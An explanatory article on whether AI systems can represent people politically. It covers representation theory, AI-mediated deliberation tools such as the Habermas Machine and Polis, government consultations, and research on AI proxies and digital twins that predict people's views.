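# Should AI systems hold representative or delegated political roles?

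## What political representation is and which roles AI might fill

Political representation is the practice of speaking, voting or deciding on behalf of other people. In modern democracies, most representatives are elected politicians and the ministers and officials they appoint. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can read, write and converse, have made it possible to hand parts of this work to software. Albania has a "minister", Diella, that began as a state agency's chatbot built on Microsoft and OpenAI technology, as Pérez reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). A candidate for a local council can promise to cast every vote as an AI system decides. In the opening scenario of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), each citizen has a digital agent that knows their political preferences, follows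 every issue on the ballot and votes for them in real time.

These systems would differ greatly in power, but they all raise the questions of whether software can represent anybody and what would make it a good or bad representative.

### What makes someone a representative

Most discussion of political representation starts from *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, which briefly defines representing as making present again. Citizens cannot all be there when legislators write the laws, so somebody makes their opinions and interests present. Pitkin noticed that people use the word in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sorts these uses into four views, the first of which has two parts.

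The two halves are authorisation and accountability, and both concern the institutions around a representative. Authorisation is the act by which people give someone the right to decide or speak for them, usually an election or an appointment. Accountability is the duty to explain one's decisions to those entitled to judge them, and to face consequences if they disapprove. Neither establishes whether the representative does the job well. An idle member of parliament who won fairly is fully authorised, and a legislature could in principle authorise a useless program by passing the right law. Imposing consequences on a program would be harder, since it has no career to lose.

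Each of Pitkin's other views has its own standard for judging a representative. In descriptive representation, the standard is resemblance, which can mean looking like the people represented or sharing their interests and experiences. An AI system fails on shared experience because it has never been unemployed or waited for a hospital bed. It might do rather well on shared opinions, because a model built from one person's answers could match that person more closely than a legislator who stands for a whole district. In symbolic representation, the standard is whether the people represented accept the symbol, such as a monarch who stands for a nation without doing much. In the last view, substantive representation, the representative should act to advance the interests of the people they represent, the principals. Theorists disagree about whether those interests are simply what people say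 they want or can be established independently of their wishes.

Pitkin never fully explained how the views fit together, and they can conflict. She suggested that people sometimes disagree about representation because they are applying different views without noticing. This can easily happen with AI too. Suppose one person objects that a program cannot represent nurses because it has never worked a night shift, and another replies that it predicts nurses' votes very accurately. The objection is about sharing nurses' experience and the reply is about acting on their preferences, so both could be right.

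Her account also treats the representative as an agent whom a principal authorises and then holds to account. Agents have aims of their own, and principals cannot watch them all the time. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) notes that political representation already has this principal-agent problem when the representatives are human. It therefore makes sense to compare an AI representative with a real politician, who has limited time and divided loyalties, rather than with an ideal one.

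Delegates and trustees differ in how closely they follow their principals, the people they represent. A delegate acts as the principals would act, a position theorists associate with James Madison. A trustee follows their own judgment of what is best for the principals, as Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 a representative should. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies the distinction to AI systems, whose designers must choose one approach or combine them.

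Later theorists moved attention from the representative to the audience. Andrew Rehfeld proposed in 2006 that a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. Michael Saward describes representation as a claim: somebody puts a person or thing forward as standing for a group, and representation comes into existence when an audience accepts the claim. Wendy Salkin (2024) studies informal representatives, whom nobody elected or selected by any formal procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salkin identifies four things an audience can do to give someone this status:

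- treat the person's statements as if the group had made them
- treat the person as a credible source on what the group values
- rely on the person's word when trying to understand what the group wants
- invite the person to stand in for the group where its interests are at stake

None of these actions requires a human speaker. If a newspaper asks a chatbot what rural voters want and prints the answer as the rural view, the chatbot has become something like an informal representative of rural voters, who may never hear about it. One proposal in AI Frontiers is that AI systems speak for animals and future generations in the legislative process. Because neither group can authorise a representative, this role could also rest only on acceptance by an audience.

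Acceptance is therefore an easy standard to meet. Salkin distinguishes it from authorisation, because an audience's acceptance gives a speaker influence but doesn't settle whether the audience was right to grant it. Treating an AI system as a representative does not give it a right to the role, but the system can have power even if nobody voted for it. Lobbyists, charities and international organisations already speak for people who never chose them, and lobbyists have sometimes written legislation word for word.

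### Three roles, in order of authority

An AI facilitator moderates, summarises or drafts for a discussion in which people take part themselves. It decides, for example, which comments belong together and how to word a statement the group might sign. It works for the whole group, and the members can overrule it by rejecting or rewriting the draft. The best-known research system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, generates candidate group statements from participants' opinions and critiques. Washington, D.C.'s technology office deployed a facilitation platform, Deliberation.io, in 2025. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* that such tools still require a human to supply every contribution at the moment the discussion needs it.

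An AI proxy removes that limit. It speaks or votes for one identified person, so it must decide that person's position on questions they may never have considered. In designs where proxies talk to each other, it also decides how to argue and when to give way. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a public platform of this sort, defines the AI representative as a persistent agent that starts from a human's views and takes part when the human cannot.

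The person behind an AI proxy can in theory overrule it at any time. A short story in Grandi's *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) illustrates this. Sylvia, a citizen of a future world federation, has a "voting avatar" that learns from the votes she casts herself each month, her emails and her conversations on social media. One evening she finds that it has suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies because of some dubious sources she had looked at out of curiosity. She spends five minutes discussing this with the avatar and clarifying her position on immigration, which she finds helpful in working out what she thinks. On most mornings, however, she ignores the day's political agenda.

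Sylvia can only overrule the decisions she looks at. The proxy in AI Frontiers would consult its owner only when her past behaviour did not clearly indicate a position. The amount of authority a proxy has therefore varies a lot with its design. A proxy that suggests a vote is close to a voting guide, whereas one that casts the vote has real power, at least over its owner's share of the outcome. Sylvia also controls only her own avatar, so she is still bound by the result if other people's avatars outvote hers.

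An AI office-holder is an AI system presented as holding, or standing for, a public office. Its decisions would apply to everyone under the office's authority, including people who opposed giving it the job. This is the main difference from a society of AI proxies, where each of many agents answers to its own human. Who can overrule an AI office-holder depends on the legal arrangement. Sometimes a human legally holds the seat and promises to carry out the system's decisions, but can break that promise. When a government gives the title to the system itself, as with Diella, the title alone is not enough to determine who can reverse a decision. Philosophers have mostly discussed AI systems that exercise the full powers of an office as a hypothetical. For example, *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* cites work by Lechterman on AI agents that serve as elected officials and negotiate legislative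 compromises with other officials.

The roles are ordered by formal authority, but their order by actual influence could be the reverse. A facilitator that drafts the conclusions of a hundred citizens' assemblies may shape more policy than a minister whose main activity is appearing in videos.

A human official who uses AI is a separate and much more common case. Rymon (2025), in *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, reviews how LLMs can summarise large amounts of material for legislators, support policy development, help draft bills and detect loopholes. The official still holds the office, makes the decision and answers to the voters, so the AI system is a tool and fills no representative role. This distinction can become less clear in practice because of what Rymon discusses as "automation bias", the tendency of people who supervise a machine to defer to it too much. A minister who signs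 whatever the system produces still legally holds the role but no longer performs much of it.

### What an LLM agent is

Nearly all these systems are LLM agents. An LLM takes in text and produces more text. An agent is an LLM inside a program that gives it a goal and information, lets it take actions, and runs it again with the results, so it can carry out a task of many steps without a person prompting each one. An AI proxy's goal is to represent a certain person, its information is some record of that person's views, and its actions are messages and votes. In Anthis and colleagues' system, an agent first interviews the person about the policy topic. It then joins a group discussion with other people's agents, where each agent sends one message per round and a separate "Policy Writer" agent keeps revising a draft policy in response. The underlying model can be an ordinary commercial one,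 and these researchers ran their agents on models from five developers. Another method is fine-tuning, which adjusts some of the model's internal parameters using examples of people's choices.

### From e-democracy to LLM agents

Anthis and colleagues trace the idea back to *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy* (Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi, 2005), though that paper proposed software agents mainly to make e-democracy tools easier for developers to build. These were digital tools that help citizens take part in public life, for instance by attending conventions or voting for a candidate. Martin Hilbert wrote about "deliberationware" in 2007.

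In 2018, two people set out clear versions of the proposal to give each citizen an agent. Grandi, a computer scientist who studies voting, proposed the voting avatars of Sylvia's story. César Hidalgo, who builds public data platforms, came up with "augmented democracy" that January, in a conversation in Santiago de Chile with friends and a newspaper editor who were worried about the future of democracy.

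Both were responding to the disappointing record of online direct democracy. Grandi notes that 8% of eligible citizens took part when Madrid held an electronic vote on renovating one of its most important squares. Hidalgo writes in *Augmented Democracy* that only a few proposals on the city's participation platform ever received more than a few dozen votes, even though €30 million of public investment was up for decision in one round. Hidalgo concluded that the obstacle was people's limited time and attention, which better communication technology would not fix.

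Augmented democracy would get around the shortage with digital twins, models that combine data about a person with information about a bill before parliament to predict how that person would vote. Users would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, correct the twin's mistakes, and withdraw their data at any time. Hidalgo wanted the first systems to be unofficial and non-binding, and did not propose to replace existing democracy. In one thought experiment, every twin copies the vote of its user's elected representative, which reproduces the present system. The twins' freedom could then be increased gradually.

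Hidalgo admitted that the poor quality of software agents at the time was a serious practical problem. Hidalgo owned an Alexa, a Jibo robot and a Nespresso machine, and only the coffee machine worked reliably.

LLMs changed this, because policy proposals and people's opinions are both expressed in ordinary language. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) also argues for using them because many suppliers compete, and people who can switch suppliers are harder to manipulate. Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo published a first test in 2024, using data from volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The fine-tuned models generally predicted these choices better than assuming that everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate on their own political side. The models only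 made predictions and did not argue or vote for anyone. By 2026, researchers had gone further. *Habermolt* reports on agents that deliberate for members of the public, and Anthis and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 746 people in which agents spoke for them.

### The work a representative has to do

Accurate prediction is one part of representing someone. Human politicians do the other parts too, often without thinking of them as separate, but anyone who builds an AI representative has to provide for each. An AI facilitator helps with deliberating and combining views and leaves the rest to people, while AI proxies and AI office-holders must do every part.

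1. Learn what the principals think. A politician has elections, polls and conversations to go on. An AI proxy may have an interview, a questionnaire or years of email, and will still miss things.
2. Decide how to act for them, as a delegate, as a trustee or as some mixture of the two.
3. Deliberate, which means exchanging reasons with others before a decision and being open to a change of mind. It is not obvious what a change of mind amounts to when the one who changes is an agent and the person it speaks for was absent.
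4. Combine many people's views into one decision. This takes an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns individual views or votes into a collective result, and under almost any such rule some people lose.
5. Obtain the principals' consent, and respect the limits they set and their right to withdraw it.
6. Answer for the result to the people who have to live with it.

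## AI as a facilitator of discussion among people

Two well-documented AI facilitators help groups find common ground in different ways. The Habermas Machine, built mainly at Google DeepMind, writes a single text that everyone in a group might endorse. Polis, an open-source platform from 2012, maps who agrees with whom, and the participants do the writing.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The system takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe it as a "caucus mediator", a go-between who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The participants never talk to each other. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question,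 such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions, for example 32.
3. A second model, the "personalised reward model", uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the drafts that do best.
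5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person writes a private critique of the winner. The models produce new drafts that take the critiques into account, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule satisfies independence of clones, which means that near-copies of a draft do not split its support. This is useful because a language model can easily produce ten versions of the same compromise.

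Steps 3 and 4 simulate an election, which is the main difference between this system and a chatbot told to find common ground. When the researchers tested the system with different parts removed, they found that the simulated election did the most to raise the group's endorsement. Both models are fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, an old and fairly small DeepMind model, but they did better at this task than the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro with only a prompt.

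### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 UK residents. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their drafts in response to critiques.

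The critiques seem to help. In three larger cohorts, participants chose the revised statement over the original winner 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer a text simply because they have put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the "revised" drafts came from a version of the machine that had not received the critiques. Groups ranked the drafts that used the critiques above those that did not.

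Agreement within groups also rose, by about eight points on average. The researchers measured it as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 60 points. In the first cohort, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change.

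In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that much of the convergence comes from the procedure of collecting private opinions and sharing a draft, rather than from the AI. Participants said they had moved closer to the group in 30% of rounds and had not moved in 60%.

To check whether the machine ignored minorities, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured where it fell between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones, so dissenters who wrote critiques got more than proportional weight. People's own opinions still shifted more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for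 the minority.

In 2023, 200 people chosen to match the UK population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly over three weekly one-hour sessions. There was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The sessions left out the expert testimony that a normal citizens' assembly includes, and no real decision depended on the outcome, so they don't show how people would behave if one did.

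### From five people to a thousand

A human mediator can compete with the machine in a group of five, but can't read a thousand opinions and draft a fair statement in an afternoon. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler et al., 2026) considers larger groups. It starts from the "trilemma" of the political scientist James Fishkin, who argues that democratic reforms struggle to achieve broad participation, political equality and thoughtful deliberation at once. A referendum counts everyone equally but doesn't require anyone to think the issue through. Online forums let many people argue, but organised or well-resourced groups can dominate them. Fishkin's own deliberative polls inform a representative sample of people and have them discuss the issue in a structured way, which is hard to do with a whole population.

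The paper argues that AI mediation could ease this tension, but attaches conditions to each of the three goals. Equality depends on the reward model being equally accurate for everyone. If it is less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, they are disadvantaged like voters given a confusing ballot. The drafts must also cover a fair range of views, because even a fair election among 32 similar candidates does little for someone who dislikes them all.

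*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes a layered process for participation, which is still only a proposal. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and an AI would find common ground at each table. It would then treat the tables' statements as opinions and look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking one text against a thousand opinions.

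The original system does least for the quality of deliberation. It does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Tessler and co-authors suggest adding an AI assistant that answers participants' questions from vetted material, though they acknowledge that it could also steer people. Participants might also exaggerate or misstate their views to pull the draft their way, and it's hard to predict how well that would work. Tessler and co-authors regard the machine's statements as proposals for people to amend or reject, not as binding policy.

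Private mediation also removes whatever people gain from meeting each other, a concern that *Computation and Deliberation* raises in Communications of the ACM. Other AI facilitators let people talk to each other and manage whose turn it is to speak. In a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues, participants on Stanford's online deliberative polling platform rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one.

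### How Polis turns votes into groups

Polis is a consultation method that avoids the problem of drafting a joint text by never producing one. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Polis*. It uses older statistical techniques and needs no language model. The person or body running the consultation supplies a topic and some opening statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements for others to vote on, but they cannot reply to anyone.

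The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, where agree is +1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0. Hardly anyone votes on every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and drops people who voted fewer than seven times. With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the two directions in which the points differ most and uses them as the axes of a two-dimensional map.

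A method called k-means then sorts the people on the map into groups. It places a set number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its members and repeats until the groups stop changing. The software tries this with two, three, four and five centres and keeps the number that separates the groups best.

The groups matter because Polis uses them to look for consensus. For each group *g* and statement *c*, it estimates the probability that a member agrees:

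P(g, c) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

Polis multiplies these probabilities across all the groups to get a statement's consensus score, so a large group can't push a statement to the top if a small group rejects it. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. If 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one support statement A, and 65% of each group support statement B, then A has more support overall, by 76% to 65%, but B has the higher Polis score, at about 0.42 to A's 0.18.

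This protection depends on the groups being meaningful, and they may not be. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) points out that PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data, and that k-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own views. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the voting records of 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each, and found that Polis reported two groups in about three quarters of them. Polis cannot report fewer than two groups, so even a public that broadly agreed would normally appear as two groups.

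The software also starts each calculation from its previous result, so the groups partly depend on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, it differed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, but press reports and official summaries often lead with the number of groups as if it were a fact about the public. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after voting closes.

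### What governments did with the results

The best-known case is Taiwan's vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic technologists set up at a minister's request. In the summer of 2015, it ran a four-week Polis survey about Uber. According to Shareable, the 3,000 participants agreed on a handful of points. Taxi companies and Uber then joined a public meeting that August, transcribed in archive.tw's *UberX consultation* (2015).

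In October 2016 the government issued rules for a new kind of taxi that passengers book by phone or online (Taipei Times, 2016). Audrey Tang, who became Taiwan's digital minister that year, later said in an interview on archive.tw that this category, which permits surge pricing, came out of the consultation. The link between an online consultation and a rule is unusually clear here, but the new rules didn't end the conflict. Two months later the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services from T$150,000 to T$25 million, or about $780,000, according to Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). In 2019 the transport ministry was still writing rules aimed at Uber, this time to stop it from offering taxi services through car rental firms (Taipei Times, 2019).

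vTaiwan has since added more discussion to the process. In its consultation on AI regulation, Polis identified the most divisive statements, and participants voted on them before and after a facilitated conversation, as *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes. The Polis report found five opinion groups, which is also the most that the software can report.

Austria ran five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 people in 2022 to inform its national climate assembly. Aufstehen, a left-wing German political movement, held the largest conversation in Gelauff's collection. In 2018 it asked its early supporters what it should stand for, and more than 33,000 people voted.

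Washington, D.C. began piloting Deliberation.io in July 2025. The platform asks people a policy question and then asks follow-up questions about their answers, a process that The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) calls a Socratic dialogue. Users can also read and vote on other people's responses. More than 100 residents took part in the opening session, which combined the platform with ordinary breakout groups. According to the DC Office of the Chief Technology Officer's *AI Public Listening Session* (2025), they mainly wanted a single, simple way into government services, without having to know which agency does what. The office promised to use this feedback in its decisions on AI and web portals, and wrote that the feedback "validates" a $4.5 million investment in modernising the portals.

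Validation is weak evidence that participants had influence, since officials could have made the same investment without asking anyone. It's also unclear whom the participants represented, because the platform doesn't check where users live. In StateScoop's *Washington, D.C.'s civic engagement platform is bringing residents into AI policymaking*, the city's chief technology officer says this is an advantage because the city wants to hear from commuters too.

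California has gone furthest in making such consultations permanent. Its programme, Engaged California, began after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, when thousands of residents helped produce 19 recommendations for the recovery. In May 2026 the state opened it to all residents for a consultation on AI. *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (Digital Watch, 2026) describes two planned phases, in which anyone can contribute online and a smaller representative group then meets for live discussions. This is a sensible answer to the trilemma, because the open phase provides participation and the representative group provides equality and time to think.

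An October report listed three priorities from the public's input: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) relays the governor's office's statement that the recommendations will help guide policy. Almost any later policy could satisfy that commitment. A bill described in CalMatters' *AB 2103* would give the programme a legal basis and a procedure for choosing topics, if the legislature funds it. The bill seems to have passed, since Harvard's Ash Center has a commentary titled "California Writes Public Deliberation Into Law".

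### Do agreeable statements hide disagreement?

A system that maximises endorsement can score well by producing statements too vague to disagree with. A group split over votes for 16-year-olds could unanimously endorse a statement that young people deserve a say in their future, and be no closer to a decision. Tessler and co-authors accept that this could happen in large groups, where optimising for endorsement "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance".

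Their small-group results are more reassuring. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. Participants rated their position on the underlying proposal before and after the discussion, and these ratings converged, which a platitude alone seems unlikely to have caused. However, the panel found no significant difference between the machine and the humans in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

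A group statement can also record a disagreement, by saying that the group agrees on one point and is divided on another. This seems like the best reply to the objection, but it requires a designer who wants to know about disagreement and doesn't just reward approval. Polis reports divisive statements alongside popular ones by default. Its list of consensus statements could still be full of platitudes, because it's easy to write something that most people will click "agree" on. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

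The risk is greater when an LLM summarises thousands of comments for officials and the people who wrote them never vote on the summary. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute, which the city could hardly have done by hand. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, cites this as an example of the benefits but warns that current tools drop uncommon views, overstate agreement and sometimes produce plausible summaries of things nobody said. When comments come in several languages, the summary tends to adopt the framing of the majority's language.

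Weinberg illustrates the problem with an invented consultation on healthcare. Many of the Spanish-language responses are about undocumented residents' access to care, but the summary files them under "access and affordability". It also describes broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure", when respondents are split between supporters of rural clinics and supporters of urban hospitals. With 15,000 responses, neither the participants nor the organisers could easily notice these errors. Weinberg proposes showing people how the system categorised their comments, letting them report mistakes, and barring any tool that loses minority views more often than human summarisers do. Applying that bar would require independent tests on consultations where humans have already read every response. The tests would also show how common the errors are.

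### Who controls the agenda?

Consultations give power to whoever designs them, with or without AI. During the Yellow Vests protests of 2019, the French government and the protesters used the same company's technology to run rival online debates. According to Rymon, the government's version limited people to four themes and a restrictive questionnaire, and didn't let them debate or see which proposals were popular. The protesters' version had eight themes and let people argue, vote and see the rankings.

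An AI facilitator adds choices that are harder to see. In the typical Polis conversation in Gelauff's collection, the convener wrote 23 opening statements. Conveners rejected about 45% of participants' statements overall, although a few large conversations account for much of this and the typical convener rejected far fewer. Polis does not tell participants when a moderator rejects their statement. There is little sign that conveners were suppressing unpopular opinions, since the statements they rejected drew more passes than comparable ones but not significantly more disagreement. The rejected statements may mostly have been confusing or off topic.

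The order of statements also matters, because in conversations with many statements, participants voted on only about 15% of them. Polis chooses the next statement by a weighted lottery that favours statements people agree with. After ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with has 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one everyone disagreed with. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug removed this weighting and gave every statement the same chance of being shown. Governments that used Polis in that period therefore ran a different kind of consultation from the one its documentation describes.

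Defenders of AI facilitation can reply that human moderators have the same power and leave less of a record of how they use it. Gelauff could find the bug in Polis because its code is public. In the Habermas Machine study, outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to reflect the writer's own opinion, and Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that slanted statements explained how opinions shifted. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues more generally that AI can support people's reasoning without replacing it, as long as participants supply the input, exchange the arguments and reach the conclusions themselves.

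This is a good standard, but participants can only determine the conclusion from the options they are shown. Suppose the Habermas Machine writes 32 drafts and shows the group four. Participants can criticise all four, but they can't choose any of the other 28. The reward model has already ranked the drafts on their behalf, so the system has in effect cast a preliminary vote for each participant, though it has no vote of its own. This gives the system a small amount of delegated power, which grows when officials act on the final statement without reading the original opinions. Tessler and co-authors suggest showing participants the model's predictions of their preferences during the discussion, so that they can correct any errors.

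## How an AI proxy learns what a person thinks

The Habermas Machine predicts how people who have just written down their opinions on a topic would rank a few drafts. An AI proxy's task is harder because it must often take a position on something the person it represents has never mentioned to it. How well it does this depends heavily on the information it has about that person.

### What a proxy can learn from

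The easiest information to collect about a person is demographic, such as age, sex, education, income and party. The designer puts these details into a prompt, for example by describing a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree who lives in Rio de Janeiro, and asks the model how this person would answer. The model relies on what its training text contains about people like that. Two people with the same profile therefore get the same prediction, apart from random variation.

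Survey answers are more personal than demographic facts. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) compares agents given seven demographic facts about a person with agents also given about 175 of that person's answers to the cross-national SHARE survey. A proxy can also learn from past choices, such as votes. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Small and colleagues in which LLMs accurately predicted people's votes on new policy statements from their earlier votes. This only helps with people who have a record of such choices.

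Interviews take more of a person's time, but let people explain their reasons and circumstances. They also contain information nobody asked for. For example, if someone mentions studying full time, a model can guess that they probably don't have a boss.

Designers can use any of these sources by prompting, which means including the information in the model's input each time it answers. They can also fine-tune the model on many people's answers, so that it learns which opinions tend to accompany which profiles, and then add the individual's details in a prompt. Prompting lets the principal read and correct the record, whereas one person's opinions are hard to find among a model's parameters.

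### What makes a proxy a good one

An obvious test of a proxy is whether it gives the same answers as the person. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, call a model that passes this test a "digital clone". They argue that the test is too strict, because a proxy can phrase things differently without affecting the decision, and also too lenient, because small errors can build up over several rounds of discussion.

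They propose judging the proxy by the outcome instead. A proxy represents a person well if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have reached with the person present. "Same" here means equally good for the participants, so two differently worded statements can count as equivalent. In simplified notation, the proxy's failure to represent is:

discrepancy = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)] )

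Here ω is the outcome when people act for themselves, and ω′ is the outcome when proxies replace some or all of them. Q is a way of valuing outcomes for each participant, E is the average over repeated runs, and L measures the difference between the two averages. τ is the decision procedure, such as a vote or a mediated discussion. Taking the maximum means a proxy must do well under the least favourable procedure considered.

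Suppose a committee member would vote for a new library because it is cheap, but her proxy votes for it because it is fair. The proxy has represented her perfectly under this definition if the committee only counts votes, but it may have represented her badly if the other members read the reasons and might be persuaded by them.

The definition barely distinguishes good proxies from bad ones when one person has little influence. In an election with a million voters, a single vote almost never changes the result, so even a proxy that votes at random would nearly always produce the same outcome as the voter. The definition is more informative when proxies replace many people at once, or when the person's vote would be decisive in some of the procedures considered.

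Jarrett and colleagues tested proxies on data from 2,290 participants and 1,662 discussions in the Habermas Machine experiments. The proxies replaced participants in only one step, writing the critique of the group's draft statement. Each proxy was given its participant's opinion on the question under discussion, along with their opinions and critiques on other questions. The researchers fine-tuned two models and tested them on 462 participants whose data they had left out of training. They then reran the Habermas Machine with the proxies' critiques in place of those of one participant or the whole group.

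A model estimated that the people replaced would find the final statements about as acceptable as the originals when the proxies were fine-tuned, and clearly less acceptable when they were not. No participants rated the new statements. When the researchers replaced only one person, even the weakest proxy led to a statement fairly similar to the original, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. A proxy can thus score well because the person's critique would have made little difference.

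The researchers also varied the information they gave the proxies. A person's opinions and critiques on other questions were much more useful than demographics, and adding demographics to them made almost no difference. Jarrett and colleagues intended the proxies for simulating decision procedures before people use those procedures, and did not advocate replacing accountable decision-makers with proxies.

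### The Brazilian experiment

In a 2024 experiment by Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in Lula's and Bolsonaro's programmes. The researchers fine-tuned six LLMs on data from half of the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their political orientation, age, sex, education and location.

The most accurate model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon were right about 70%. Random guessing would score 50%. A more demanding baseline was the "bundle rule", which assumes everyone sides with their own camp's candidate. It is named for how elections make voters accept a candidate's whole bundle of policies. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons.

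The bundle rule can't predict a choice between two proposals from the same candidate, but the models predicted 65% to 77% of these choices correctly, so they had learned something besides party loyalty. They may not have learned anything specific to each person, though, because a model trained on other people's choices among the same 67 policies can learn which ones are popular with nearly everyone.

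The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers gave each policy a "win rate", the share of its pairings it won. Win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predictions for about 50 more people raised this to around 75%. When the researchers started with real data from a quarter of the participants, adding predictions gained only 7 to 10 percentage points.

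All six models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of non-graduates, even when the researchers balanced these groups in the training data. The models' answers could also depend on which policy came first in the prompt. These models were small by today's standards and had very little information about each person.

### Digital twins with more information

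Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave the models far more information about each person. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants also answered surveys, and repeated some of them two weeks later. The researchers have since updated the study with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. They tested the twins on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, after removing questions that overlapped with the interview.

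| What the prediction used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a smaller fine-tuned model | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Interviews and surveys raised accuracy most of the way to the rate at which people repeat their own answers, which is roughly the best any proxy could do. The interview needn't take two hours, since twins given a random fifth of the transcript still got 67.1% right. However, interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of what people did in games with real money, perhaps because what people say about themselves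 doesn't reliably predict how they act when something is at stake.

A larger test was much less favourable. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions each, so that anyone could build twins of them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and asked their twins the same questions.

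Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as closeness on the answer scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. Twins built from hundreds of a person's answers scored 74.8% on average, only slightly more than models with only demographics (74.6%) or with no information about the person (73.4%). Random answers scored 62.9%.

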